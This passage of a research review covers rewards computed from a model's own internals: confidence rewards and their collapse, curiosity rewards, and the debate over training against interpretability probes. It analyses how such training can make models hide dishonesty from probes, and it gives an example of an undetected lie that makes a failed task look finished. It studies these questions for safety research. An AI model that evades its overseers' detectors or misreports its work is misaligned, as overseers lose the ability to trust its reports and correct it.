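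All these experiments used policy gradients. When Zhao and colleagues instead used backpropagation to increase self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### How much does sharpening explain?

He et al. tested the sharpening account by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward, separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

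This explains why such rewards can't be relied on to correct a model's mistakes, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. If that were true, training would end with the model always giving its original majority answer to each question. That would usually be an improvement, because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. But a model that answers "1" to everything no longer gives its original majority answers, so the assumption must have failed, probably because updates made for one question change the answers to others.

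The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model also moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. With a few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each and then stop learning. With many, it keeps encountering problems on which its samples disagree, so a habit that produces agreement on all of them earns more reward than settling on any single answer.

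Test-time training benefits from this, since benchmarks are often small. When He and colleagues trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse for three passes through the data by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They could select these questions by the size of the majority, without knowing any answers. The reward was close to its maximum almost from the start, which left little to learn from, so they expect that longer training could still end in collapse. Training also stayed stable when the untrained model computed the majority labels in advance. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) likewise keeps the majority reward and changes only which questions the model trains on.

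Some models train for longer than others before they fail. With the majority reward on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200, while a related model that had already learned from worked reasoning kept a reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that models with high initial entropy gained most from confidence rewards, but the high-entropy models collapsed first in He and colleagues' comparison. Both findings could be true, since a model that has not yet learned to format its answers has more to gain early and may also have less reliable confidence.

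He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a measure of how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true answers. Across seven models, the ones that collapsed later gained more. They describe the measure as label-free, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%, and calculating reward accuracy requires the true answers. Without those answers, collapse would have to be recognised another way. Shafayat and colleagues hold back a small labelled set, 1% of DAPO, and stop training when accuracy on it peaks.

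He and colleagues think rewards will scale better if they depend on checking an answer rather than on the model's confidence in it. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. The judgements became less accurate around update 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so the result may not carry over to tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

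### Gains from rewards that contain no information

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. A rise in accuracy therefore may not mean that the reward carried information about which answers were right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three random or incorrect rewards. The first is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the answer. The second is 1 only for incorrect solutions. The third rewards agreement with a majority answer that is known to be wrong.

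The result is surprising because the basic policy gradient formula predicts that a random reward will have no effect on average, since it raises each answer's probability as often as it lowers it. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training activates memorised answers, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy when training uses clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Its training problems do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the paper argues that contamination does not explain its results.

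Under either explanation, better scores from Qwen2.5-Math are weak evidence that a confidence or majority reward taught it anything about correctness. This affects some of the main results above. Shafayat and colleagues doubled accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although they saw mostly similar patterns with Qwen3-14B-Base. Zhang and colleagues single out a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model because it kept improving.

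He et al. found something similar in a different model. They chose 32 problems for which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model to agree with those answers. Its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose. Sharpening can therefore help on questions where the model's preferred answer is right, even when nearly all the training labels are wrong.

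Researchers can separate these effects by training the same model with a random reward and comparing the results. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, the random reward severely damaged its performance. For that model, at least, the gains from self-certainty depended on what the signal measured, though the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better mathematics and how much from better formatting.

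## What do curiosity rewards show about signals from a learned world model?

Confidence rewards for language models are recent, but researchers have computed rewards from an agent's own internal model for decades. Curiosity methods, for example, reward an agent for its world model's prediction errors. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counts curiosity rewards among the few non-behaviorist rewards in textbooks. Researchers have long used these rewards to train agents while the model that produces the signal keeps changing.

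### Reward for a wrong prediction

Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first curiosity reward to 1990. He published the design in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts what the agent will observe next. The agent earns a reward whenever the prediction differs from the observation.

The controller learns to bring about situations that the world model predicts badly, and the world model learns from those situations to predict them better. As its predictions improve, the reward for those situations shrinks, and the agent becomes "bored", in Schmidhuber's term, and moves on to something else.

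### The intrinsic curiosity module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to agents that take images as input. If the reward came from errors in predicting every pixel of the next image, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze would keep earning reward, because it could never predict exactly where each leaf would be. Pathak and colleagues therefore wanted the reward to cover only things that the agent can control or that can affect it, such as another driver's car.

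Their intrinsic curiosity module has three networks:

- The encoder turns the screen at time t, written sₜ, into a list of features, φ(sₜ).
- The inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them.
- The forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen.

The reward is the forward model's squared error:

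r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose there are only two features and η is 1. The agent walks through a doorway for the first time. The forward model predicts the features (0.4, 0.5), but the encoder turns the new screen into (1.0, 0.3). The errors are −0.6 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.40, and the reward is half of that, 0.20. After many visits the forward model predicts (0.9, 0.3), and the reward for the same step falls to 0.005.

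Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and earned a game reward of 1 only on reaching it. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, the agent found the vest in every run with curiosity and in none when it used the same learning algorithm without curiosity. At 350 steps, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, though each method had only three runs. In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level.

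When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random noise, none of the agents found the vest, so the gains depended on what the curiosity reward measured.

### How the features could collapse

The forward model is trained to reduce the same squared error that the agent receives as reward. If the encoder were trained only to reduce that error, it could collapse, meaning that it would give every screen the same features. The forward model would then predict perfectly and the reward would be zero everywhere, even though the agent had learned nothing about the game.

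The inverse model guards against it, because identical features contain no information about which action the agent took. Apart from the policy's own objective, training minimises

0.8 · L_inverse + 0.2 · L_forward,

where L_inverse is the negative log of the probability that the inverse model gives to the true action. VizDoom has four actions. If the agent uses them equally often, an inverse model with constant features can only guess, so L_inverse is log 4, or 1.39. The total is 1.11 even though L_forward is zero. With features that let the inverse model give the true action a probability of 0.9, L_inverse is 0.11. Even if L_forward is 0.5, the total is only 0.18, so training favours the informative features.

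Pathak and colleagues mainly justify the inverse model as a way to ignore irrelevant detail. They tested this by filling 40% of the screen with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. This comparison doesn't test collapse, because the game determines the pixels, so training can't make them constant.

Features that predict actions may also leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argue that good features should be compact, contain all the important information, and stay stable during training. They compared several kinds of features across 54 environments, using curiosity as the only reward.

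One option was an encoder with random weights, which can't collapse because it never trains. Agents using these random features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using features from an inverse model. But the learned features seemed to transfer better. After training on one daytime level of Super Mario Bros., both kinds of agent had an advantage on a similar level, but only the agent with learned features kept an advantage when the colours changed from day to night.

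None of these agents was rewarded for scoring, so a high game score doesn't prove that an agent explored well. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates new patterns and losing returns the agent to a familiar screen, so curiosity happens to reward good play. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately guide players towards new things. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

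### Predicting a frozen random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that removes the world model and keeps only the prediction error. The method uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor learns to produce the same numbers on screens the agent has visited. Its error is usually small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so the error can serve as a reward for novelty.

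The target's outputs have no meaning and only give the predictor a fixed problem that it can learn one region at a time. The reward would be useless if the predictor learned to match the target on every possible screen, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such a predictor. Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of a second digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the second digit had lower error on new images of it.

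They also tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a novelty bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The previous best result they cite was 3,700. Even without any reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

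These were record results in 2018, but the method had limits. To finish the level, the agent had to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them immediately, and the novelty bonus gave it too little incentive to do so. Once it had collected the points it could reliably reach, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments remained novel because the agent rarely managed to reach them. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the method doesn't set how fast the reward fades with repeated visits, since this depends on how the predictor learns.

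### The noisy television

A world model can predict badly because it has seen too little or because the outcome is random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the standard terms for these, "epistemic uncertainty" and "aleatoric uncertainty", and only the first can be reduced with more experience. A curiosity reward based on prediction error doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a television in the game switches at random between two pictures, and one feature is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25 and the reward, with η = 1, is always 0.125. The familiar doorway now earns only 0.005, so an agent that maximises this reward would stay at the television.

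Schmidhuber had already described the general problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). Burda and colleagues tested it in their large-scale study with a nine-room maze, where the agent earned a game reward for reaching the last room. They added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. Features from an inverse model didn't solve the problem, even though Pathak and colleagues' agent had coped with white noise that it couldn't affect. Because the agent in the maze could change the channel, the picture was relevant to predicting its actions.

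The same failure appeared in Montezuma's Revenge without anyone adding a television. Burda and colleagues made the game less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. For comparison, they trained an agent with a reward for errors in predicting the next screen. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error never went away. This agent averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

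One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error. If a training step reduces the doorway's squared error from 0.40 to 0.30, the agent earns 0.10. The television's error stays at 0.25 on average, so the agent earns nothing on average for watching it. Schmidhuber proposed a version of this in 1991, with an extra network that estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were. He tested it in a world with 100 states, some of which responded at random. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

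Measuring a model's improvement is harder in a large world. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), which studies curiosity in robots, describes two later approaches. One compares the current model's error with that of a slowly updated copy. The other, introduced in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), learns how much error to expect in each situation and rewards departures from that baseline.

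Random network distillation avoids one source of the problem because its target always produces the same output for the same screen. But a television that keeps showing new images can still look novel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* warns that randomness can distort both novelty rewards and prediction-error rewards.

### Curiosity in language-model training

Confidence rewards make a model's answers more alike. Since 2025, several groups have used curiosity rewards to keep answers varied, usually alongside another reward for quality.

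Preference training tends to make a model's answers less diverse, so *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity module to it. After each token, a forward model predicts features of the text so far, and its prediction error becomes a bonus. The bonus is zero if the token was the policy's most probable one.

They measured diversity as the proportion of distinct word sequences across ten answers to the same prompt. On a summarisation task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.40 before preference training, 0.21 after ordinary preference training, and 0.28 with the curiosity bonus. The reward model's average score was 0.90 with ordinary training and 0.95 with the bonus, so the extra diversity didn't seem to reduce quality. However, the policy had trained against this same reward model, so the scores can't rule out over-optimisation.

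Sun and colleagues' module has no inverse model. Its inputs include the final activations of a fixed reference model, but the encoder that turns these into features trains only on the forward error, so constant features would minimise its loss. The increase in diversity suggests that the bonus had some effect, but doesn't prove that the features stayed meaningful. If they became almost constant, the tiny remaining errors could still act as random rewards, because training rescales the bonus. A comparison with a random bonus would help to settle this.

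In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted random network distillation to reasoning problems. Rewarding the novelty of every partial answer made performance much worse. Five answers to one question produced 2,434 partial answers, and short ones appeared far more often than long ones. So they scored each complete answer once and gave the novelty bonus only to wrong answers, which requires an answer key.

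They added this bonus to GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and from 67.1% to 71.3% on a set of Countdown puzzles. Results varied between runs by about one point on GSM8K and two on Countdown, so the GSM8K gain is fairly weak evidence. They also report a 22.23% improvement on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. Tiny networks separate from the language model compute the bonus, so it measures what is new to those networks, which may not be new to the language model.

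*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) tested a version that does use the language model's final activations as input, and it did worse on coding tasks than GRPO without a bonus. Both the inputs and the tasks differed from those of Gao, Pan and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

Other methods reward variety without training a predictor. Tuyls, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used a bonus based on a pretrained model's hidden activations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this bonus was as likely to solve an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained version was in 256. This comparison measures success over many attempts rather than on the first. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists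 of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

*CDE* (2025) almost reverses a confidence reward by giving a bonus to answers to which the policy assigns low probability. Such answers can also be nonsense, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a similar bonus when training a model on its own consistency, because consistency is a less useful signal when all the answers are alike. A penalty keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) is closer to the original idea, using curiosity to make vision-language agents look for observations that could prove their beliefs wrong.

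### Why novelty is an easier target than a value

Pathak and colleagues' agent shows that a reward can remain useful while the networks that compute it change throughout training. This worked because the encoder learned to support predictions of the agent's actions, and the forward model learned from what the agent saw next. The reward affected the policy's actions, but training never adjusted either network to increase the reward.

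A language model with a live probe lacks this separation, because the policy and the representation share weights. To copy the curiosity design, a trainer would need another task that kept the concept's representation accurate, perhaps with separate updates for the system's beliefs and its desires. Curiosity already has such a task, because the agent can check each prediction against the next screen. But an agent that has just carried out a plan may observe nothing that reveals whether the plan was honest or good for people. Random network distillation avoids the problem by freezing its target, which it can do because the target doesn't represent a concept. A frozen model used to detect a value concept would have to be accurate as well as stable.

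A curiosity reward is also supposed to shrink as the agent learns. If it draws an agent to a pointless corner of a maze, the agent soon learns to predict the corner and the reward fades. This corrects many mistakes, but not the reward for noise, which the agent can't learn to predict. A reward for honesty shouldn't shrink with practice, because the hundredth honest answer matters as much as the first. So if an honesty probe gives a high score to some kind of dishonest answer, repeating that kind of answer won't make the reward disappear.

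Fading would be harmful in a reward meant to teach a value. Pathak and colleagues trained their Mario agent on the first level and then on the third, still using only curiosity. The agent reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and it received almost no reward because it could already predict everything before that point. Its behaviour deteriorated, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97.5. An AI whose reward for helping people faded in the same way might gradually stop helping them.

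## Does training on a readout separate it from its concept?

With a live readout, the average reward can rise because the model gives high-scoring answers more often, or because the same answers now produce activations that score higher. The basic policy gradient formula accounts only for the first effect, because it treats each answer's reward as fixed.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let r(x, y; θ) be the probe's score for answer y to question x, where θ stands for the network's weights. The average reward for the question is

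J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y; θ),

with one term for each possible answer. The probability π and the score r both depend on θ, so the product rule from calculus gives

∇J = Σ r · ∇π + Σ π · ∇r.

Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, both sums are averages over the policy's own answers:

∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π ] + E[ ∇r ].

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which changes how often the policy produces each answer. The second is the average change in the score of a fixed answer, so following it changes the activations. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive this formula for any average in which the same parameters affect both what the system samples and how the sample scores.

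Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4. A truth probe scores the two answers 0.8 and 0.3, and these scores are the rewards, so the average reward is 0.6. A small change to the weights raises the probability of Canberra by 0.01 and both scores by 0.02. The change in probability adds 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.005 to the average, and the change in scores adds 0.02. Four-fifths of the increase comes from higher scores for the same two answers, and the false answer's score rises as much as the true one's.

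For most rewards the second term is zero. A person's rating of a given answer, a software test result, and a score from a frozen copy don't depend on the policy's weights. The term matters only when the readout is live and the trainer backpropagates through it. Schulman and colleagues note that gradient estimates based on a score's derivative usually vary less from sample to sample than estimates based on the score alone. They compare two ways to estimate the same gradient, so their point applies only loosely here, but it suggests that the term that moves the activations may be the less noisy one.

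A trainer can also use the second term alone. The network processes fixed text, and training adjusts the weights to change the activations' score. The score is then part of the loss, and the policy doesn't need to generate anything.

### A case in two dimensions

Whether a higher score improves behaviour depends on which parts of the activations the later layers use. Suppose the activations have only two entries, h = (0.2, 0.3), and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0). The score w·h is the first entry, 0.2. Suppose also that the later layers use the direction b = (0, 1) to determine how honest the answer is, so honesty is the second entry, 0.3.

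Moving h along w raises the score fastest. Two steps of 0.5 take h to (1.2, 0.3), increasing the score from 0.2 to 1.2 and leaving honesty at 0.3.

Now suppose that the later layers use b = (0.6, 0.8) instead. Honesty starts at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. The same two steps raise the score to 1.2 as before, but they also raise honesty to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.96. In general, when w has length 1, a step of length s along it changes honesty by

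s · (w·b).

The product w·b is 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If it were negative, raising the probe's score would make the model less honest.

We can't infer this number from a probe's accuracy before training. If the honest examples all have high values in both entries, a probe that reads only the first will be accurate, even if the model's answers depend only on the second. In the simplest form of decoupling, training then raises the first entry alone, which breaks the correlation that made the probe accurate.

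Real networks are more complicated than this example. Training adjusts weights rather than activations, each update affects many inputs at once, and later layers don't usually depend on a single direction. The example shows that a score can rise without changing behaviour, but not how often this happens.

### When the gradient stops before the readout

Reinforcement learning for language models normally leaves out the second term, because the algorithm receives the score as a plain number. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a forum post from July, emphasizes this. No part of the update pushes the network to produce the same text with different activations, so any pressure on the activations is indirect.

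Indirect pressure can still matter if the readout is live, because each update also changes the activations, so the score of a fixed sentence can drift up or down as a side effect. According to the July post, this drift also occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward.

Drift is undirected, but later updates reinforce whatever it produces. Suppose that after several hundred updates the probe scores the Sydney answer 0.8 and the Canberra answer 0.7. The next update will make Sydney more likely, although no earlier update was directed at raising its score.

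The probe's original mistakes matter too, even if its readings never drift. Suppose a policy produces 100 honest answers and 100 dishonest ones, and the probe classifies 95% of each group correctly. It labels 95 of the honest answers and 5 of the dishonest ones as honest. If training continues until the policy produces only the kinds of answers that the probe labels honest, in the same proportions, dishonesty will have fallen from 50% to 5%. But the probe, which used to detect 95% of the dishonest answers, will detect none of those that remain.

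### The case against training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He says that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

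In the example with 200 answers, the fall in dishonesty is the first effect and the probe's new failure to detect dishonesty is the second. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the size of either. He is writing about systems that are more capable than their overseers and consider options that people can't foresee. In such a system, a small amount of undetected dishonesty could do more harm than a large amount that can be detected.

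*AGI Ruin* also gives one of the best reasons for such training. Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky worries that good behaviour may be a pretence, and he thinks nobody has a general way to put particular inner properties, rather than outward ones, into a system. A reward based on activations is an attempt to train those inner properties.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the practice its best-known name, "the Most Forbidden Technique", in 2025. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the tools people use to analyse that process. People use those tools to detect misbehaviour. If training teaches the model to defeat them, people can no longer see how it is thinking when they most need to.

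These are separate objections. One is that the training won't make the model behave better, and the other is that it will ruin a test. The second applies even if the training works, because the developers would have trouble proving that it had worked.

A March 2026 reply on the same forum focuses on early training. If the probe starts out accurate, nearly all the answers it rewards are good, so the policy should mostly learn to be good. In the example, 95 of the 100 rewarded answers are honest. The reply assumes that the gradient doesn't pass through the probe. Its author expects putting the probe score in the loss to fail, because shifting the activations slightly is much easier to learn than changing a complicated behaviour.

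How long this early advantage lasts depends on what else the policy is rewarded for. Suppose an undetected lie gets one more point of reward than an honest answer, perhaps because it makes a failed task look finished. If training gives equal weight to increasing reward and staying close to the current policy, each round multiplies the odds of lying by about 2.7. Lies would then rise from 5 per 100 answers to more than half after three rounds. If lying brought no extra reward, the rate would stay at 5 per 100.

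### Keeping beliefs and desires apart

Byrnes responded to both critics in February 2026, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with them about language models, writing that training one on interpretability is almost certainly a very bad idea unless the tools become good enough to catch every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends the technique only for brain-like systems.

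In such a system, the beliefs are in the world model, which learns by prediction, and the desires are in the value function, which learns from reward. The probe reads the beliefs, and its output affects the reward. Byrnes says "the loop doesn't close" because the reward updates only the desires.

The two-term gradient shows what this achieves. Divide the weights into θ_B for beliefs and θ_D for desires. The probe's score for a given thought depends only on θ_B, and the reward changes only θ_D, so the second term is

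E[ ∇r ] = 0, where the gradient is taken over θ_D.

Blocking the gradient in a language model still lets the first term update the weights that produce the activations, so the readings can drift. Byrnes's design is better because those updates never reach the beliefs directly. The curiosity agents of Pathak and colleagues had a similar separation.

Beliefs also have a source of correction that desires lack, a point Yudkowsky makes in a different argument. A wrong belief leads to failed predictions, which training can use to correct it, but nothing in the world corrects a goal that matches the reward in training and fails elsewhere. An honesty probe therefore reads beliefs that prediction keeps fairly accurate, but prediction does not keep the probe itself accurate.

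On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction saying that he had oversimplified. Suppose the beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. No learning signal would create the second plan or push the beliefs towards it, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make it more likely. A plan partway there might also get some reward, so the system could reach the second plan in small steps. The separation keeps training from directly damaging the probe's readings, but the reward can still reinforce whatever the probe misses. Byrnes still thinks this is much less obviously doomed than the same approach in a language model.

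A commenter proposed a simpler reason for the success of human compassion: an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful in many parts of life. Byrnes replied that this usefulness keeps the picture accurate but doesn't preserve its connection to the reward. Someone can know that a friend is angry and still have learned habits of attention that prevent the usual emotional reaction. He thinks this happens often, and that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than they seem in theory. He also accepts that the whole approach may not be viable.

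It is unclear whether anyone could build this separation into a language model, where the same weights seem to serve both purposes. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which restricts which weights a training signal can update, so that the probe's reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. But the commenter didn't know whether such weights exist, or whether a designer could create them without making the model less capable.

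### Not fighting gradient descent

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, defends training on the internals of present-day networks. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he accepts that the critics are right about simple versions, since networks trained to keep a detector's score low have sometimes done so without changing their behavior. He thinks many methods fail because they work against what the network is learning from the training data. His principle is that methods should not work against gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

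His main example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. A developer who wants only the arithmetic could find the direction u that represents pirate speech and remove it from each gradient g:

g′ = g − (g·u)u.

McGrath reports that this fails because the model learns another way to represent what the data require. The two-dimensional case suggests why. Let pirate speech depend on the direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the developer has identified u = (1, 0). The texts push the activations along b, so a step of length 1 raises pirate speech by 1. Removing the first entry leaves the step (0, 0.8), which still raises it by 0.64. This only slows the process, since three steps now raise pirate speech about as much as two did before.

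McGrath wants a way to choose which lessons a model learns from a text. Interpretability tools would split each update into parts with labels such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and an algorithm would decide which parts the model learns. A language model with a written set of principles might eventually make these choices for every training example. The approach requires tools that find and label the important parts correctly, and McGrath admits that current methods can shape only relatively simple behaviour. Sceptics on the forums replied that the training pressure would move to unlabelled parts of the network.

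McGrath takes the worry about auditing seriously and suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. The training tools have to take little compute because they run constantly. The test tools can be slow and thorough because developers need to run them only once before a release. But tools that share an assumption about how networks represent concepts might fail together, and he says the idea would need extensive testing before use on a leading model. Goodfire's own evidence comes mostly from rewards computed from a frozen copy of the model, where the second term is zero.

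### An empirical question?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) partly in response to criticism of Goodfire. He argues that nobody yet knows whether companies should use these methods on their best models, and that refusing to find out would be a mistake.

He points out that all training optimises some stand-in for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for a model's outputs but not for its internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify internally, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not only because the model knows someone is watching.

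Nanda expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to reach. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If the task also has a good solution, the probe can be much less robust, because it only needs to make the bad solution less attractive than the good one. The July post uses a similar idea to explain why probe rewards have worked against hallucination. A model can easily learn to earn the reward honestly, by stating what it knows and admitting ignorance about the rest.

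This helps predict where training on a readout is dangerous. A model can easily admit ignorance to earn a reward, but being honest about a plan that would fail if people knew about it is much harder. Yudkowsky worries most about cases of the second kind.

Researchers can keep refitting the probe as the network changes, for example every 100 updates. This would correct for drift and probably make the training more effective, but it worries Nanda more than keeping the probe fixed. Training with a fixed probe puts pressure on one direction, and researchers can probably fit a new probe afterwards. Repeated refitting might eventually produce a network in which no probe can find the concept. A commenter wasn't convinced, asking why a concept that had moved from one readable direction to another should next become unreadable. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether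 the concept is readable at all.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a probe score does more damage in the reward or in the loss. Nanda was less concerned about the reward. Another commenter guessed that the reward would be worse, because backpropagating through a single probe would probably defeat only that probe, while a habit learned through the reward might defeat many. The same commenter added that a reward model is much like a probe on the last layer, and that years of training against reward models don't seem to have ruined interpretability. This is only weak reassurance about live probes, because reward models normally stay fixed while the policy trains.

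Another commenter on Nanda's post worried about the burden of proof. The commenter expects companies to use any method that appears to cure a bad behaviour unless somebody shows that it hides the behaviour instead, which requires a detector that the training hasn't affected. Nanda replied that interpretability is a collection of tools, and that some could still work when others break. He also questioned how much there is to lose at present, since he knows of no lie detector that he would trust. If he is right, damaging today's tools would be a small loss, but the loss will grow as the tools improve.

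*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a rule that both sides might accept. Developers may train on any measure of good behaviour, internal or external, provided they keep other measures, uncorrelated with it, for validation. It is hard to know which measures qualify, because two detectors can share a blind spot, or can both get worse when a developer trains against one of them. The post argues for training on probes rather than on a model's written reasoning, because researchers can set aside extra probes that use other layers or other data, and because people rely on reading the reasoning but can't read raw activations anyway. One commenter took this to mean that developers can use up some of their checks as long as they never use up all of them.

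### Penalising a trait's direction

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, includes a direct test of a penalty on activations. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned models on data that tends to produce an unwanted trait and tried to stop them from acquiring it.

One method added a penalty to the loss for movement along the trait's direction. It worked less well than steering, which added a vector to the activations during training. The researchers suggest that under the penalty, the model represented the trait along other directions.

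McGrath's principle predicts this outcome. The data taught the trait, but the penalty opposed it along only one direction, so the model could still learn it along others. Steering towards the trait during training avoids this conflict because the added vector already produces the shift that fits the data, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it. The researchers interpret the result as the trait moving elsewhere, but a penalty that was too weak could also give a disappointing result.

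### Self-other overlap

A loss on activations has worked better in another setting. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained models to represent themselves and others in similar ways. They took the idea from neuroscience, where some studies have found that the brain's responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlap more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

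The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one pair, the first prompt says that "you" want to steal an item and asks about suggesting a room to yourself. The second says that Bob wants to steal it and asks about suggesting a room to Bob. The network processes both, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer:

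L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where aᵢ and cᵢ are the entries for the "you" prompt and the Bob prompt. If the activations were (0.4, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1), the loss would be (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together. The prompts are fixed and the model generates no answers, so this is training on the second term alone. It also needs no labels for honesty.

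Carauleanu and colleagues tested the models with a story in which the model shares a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds an expensive object, another holds a cheap one, and both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive one. Bob asks which room it is in, and naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Two other stories, Treasure Hunt and Escape Room, did not appear in the training prompts. In Treasure Hunt, the model and Bob compete for a valuable object, and in Escape Room, they need a key that is in one of two rooms.

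| Model | Burglar story, before | Burglar story, after | Treasure Hunt, after | Escape Room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

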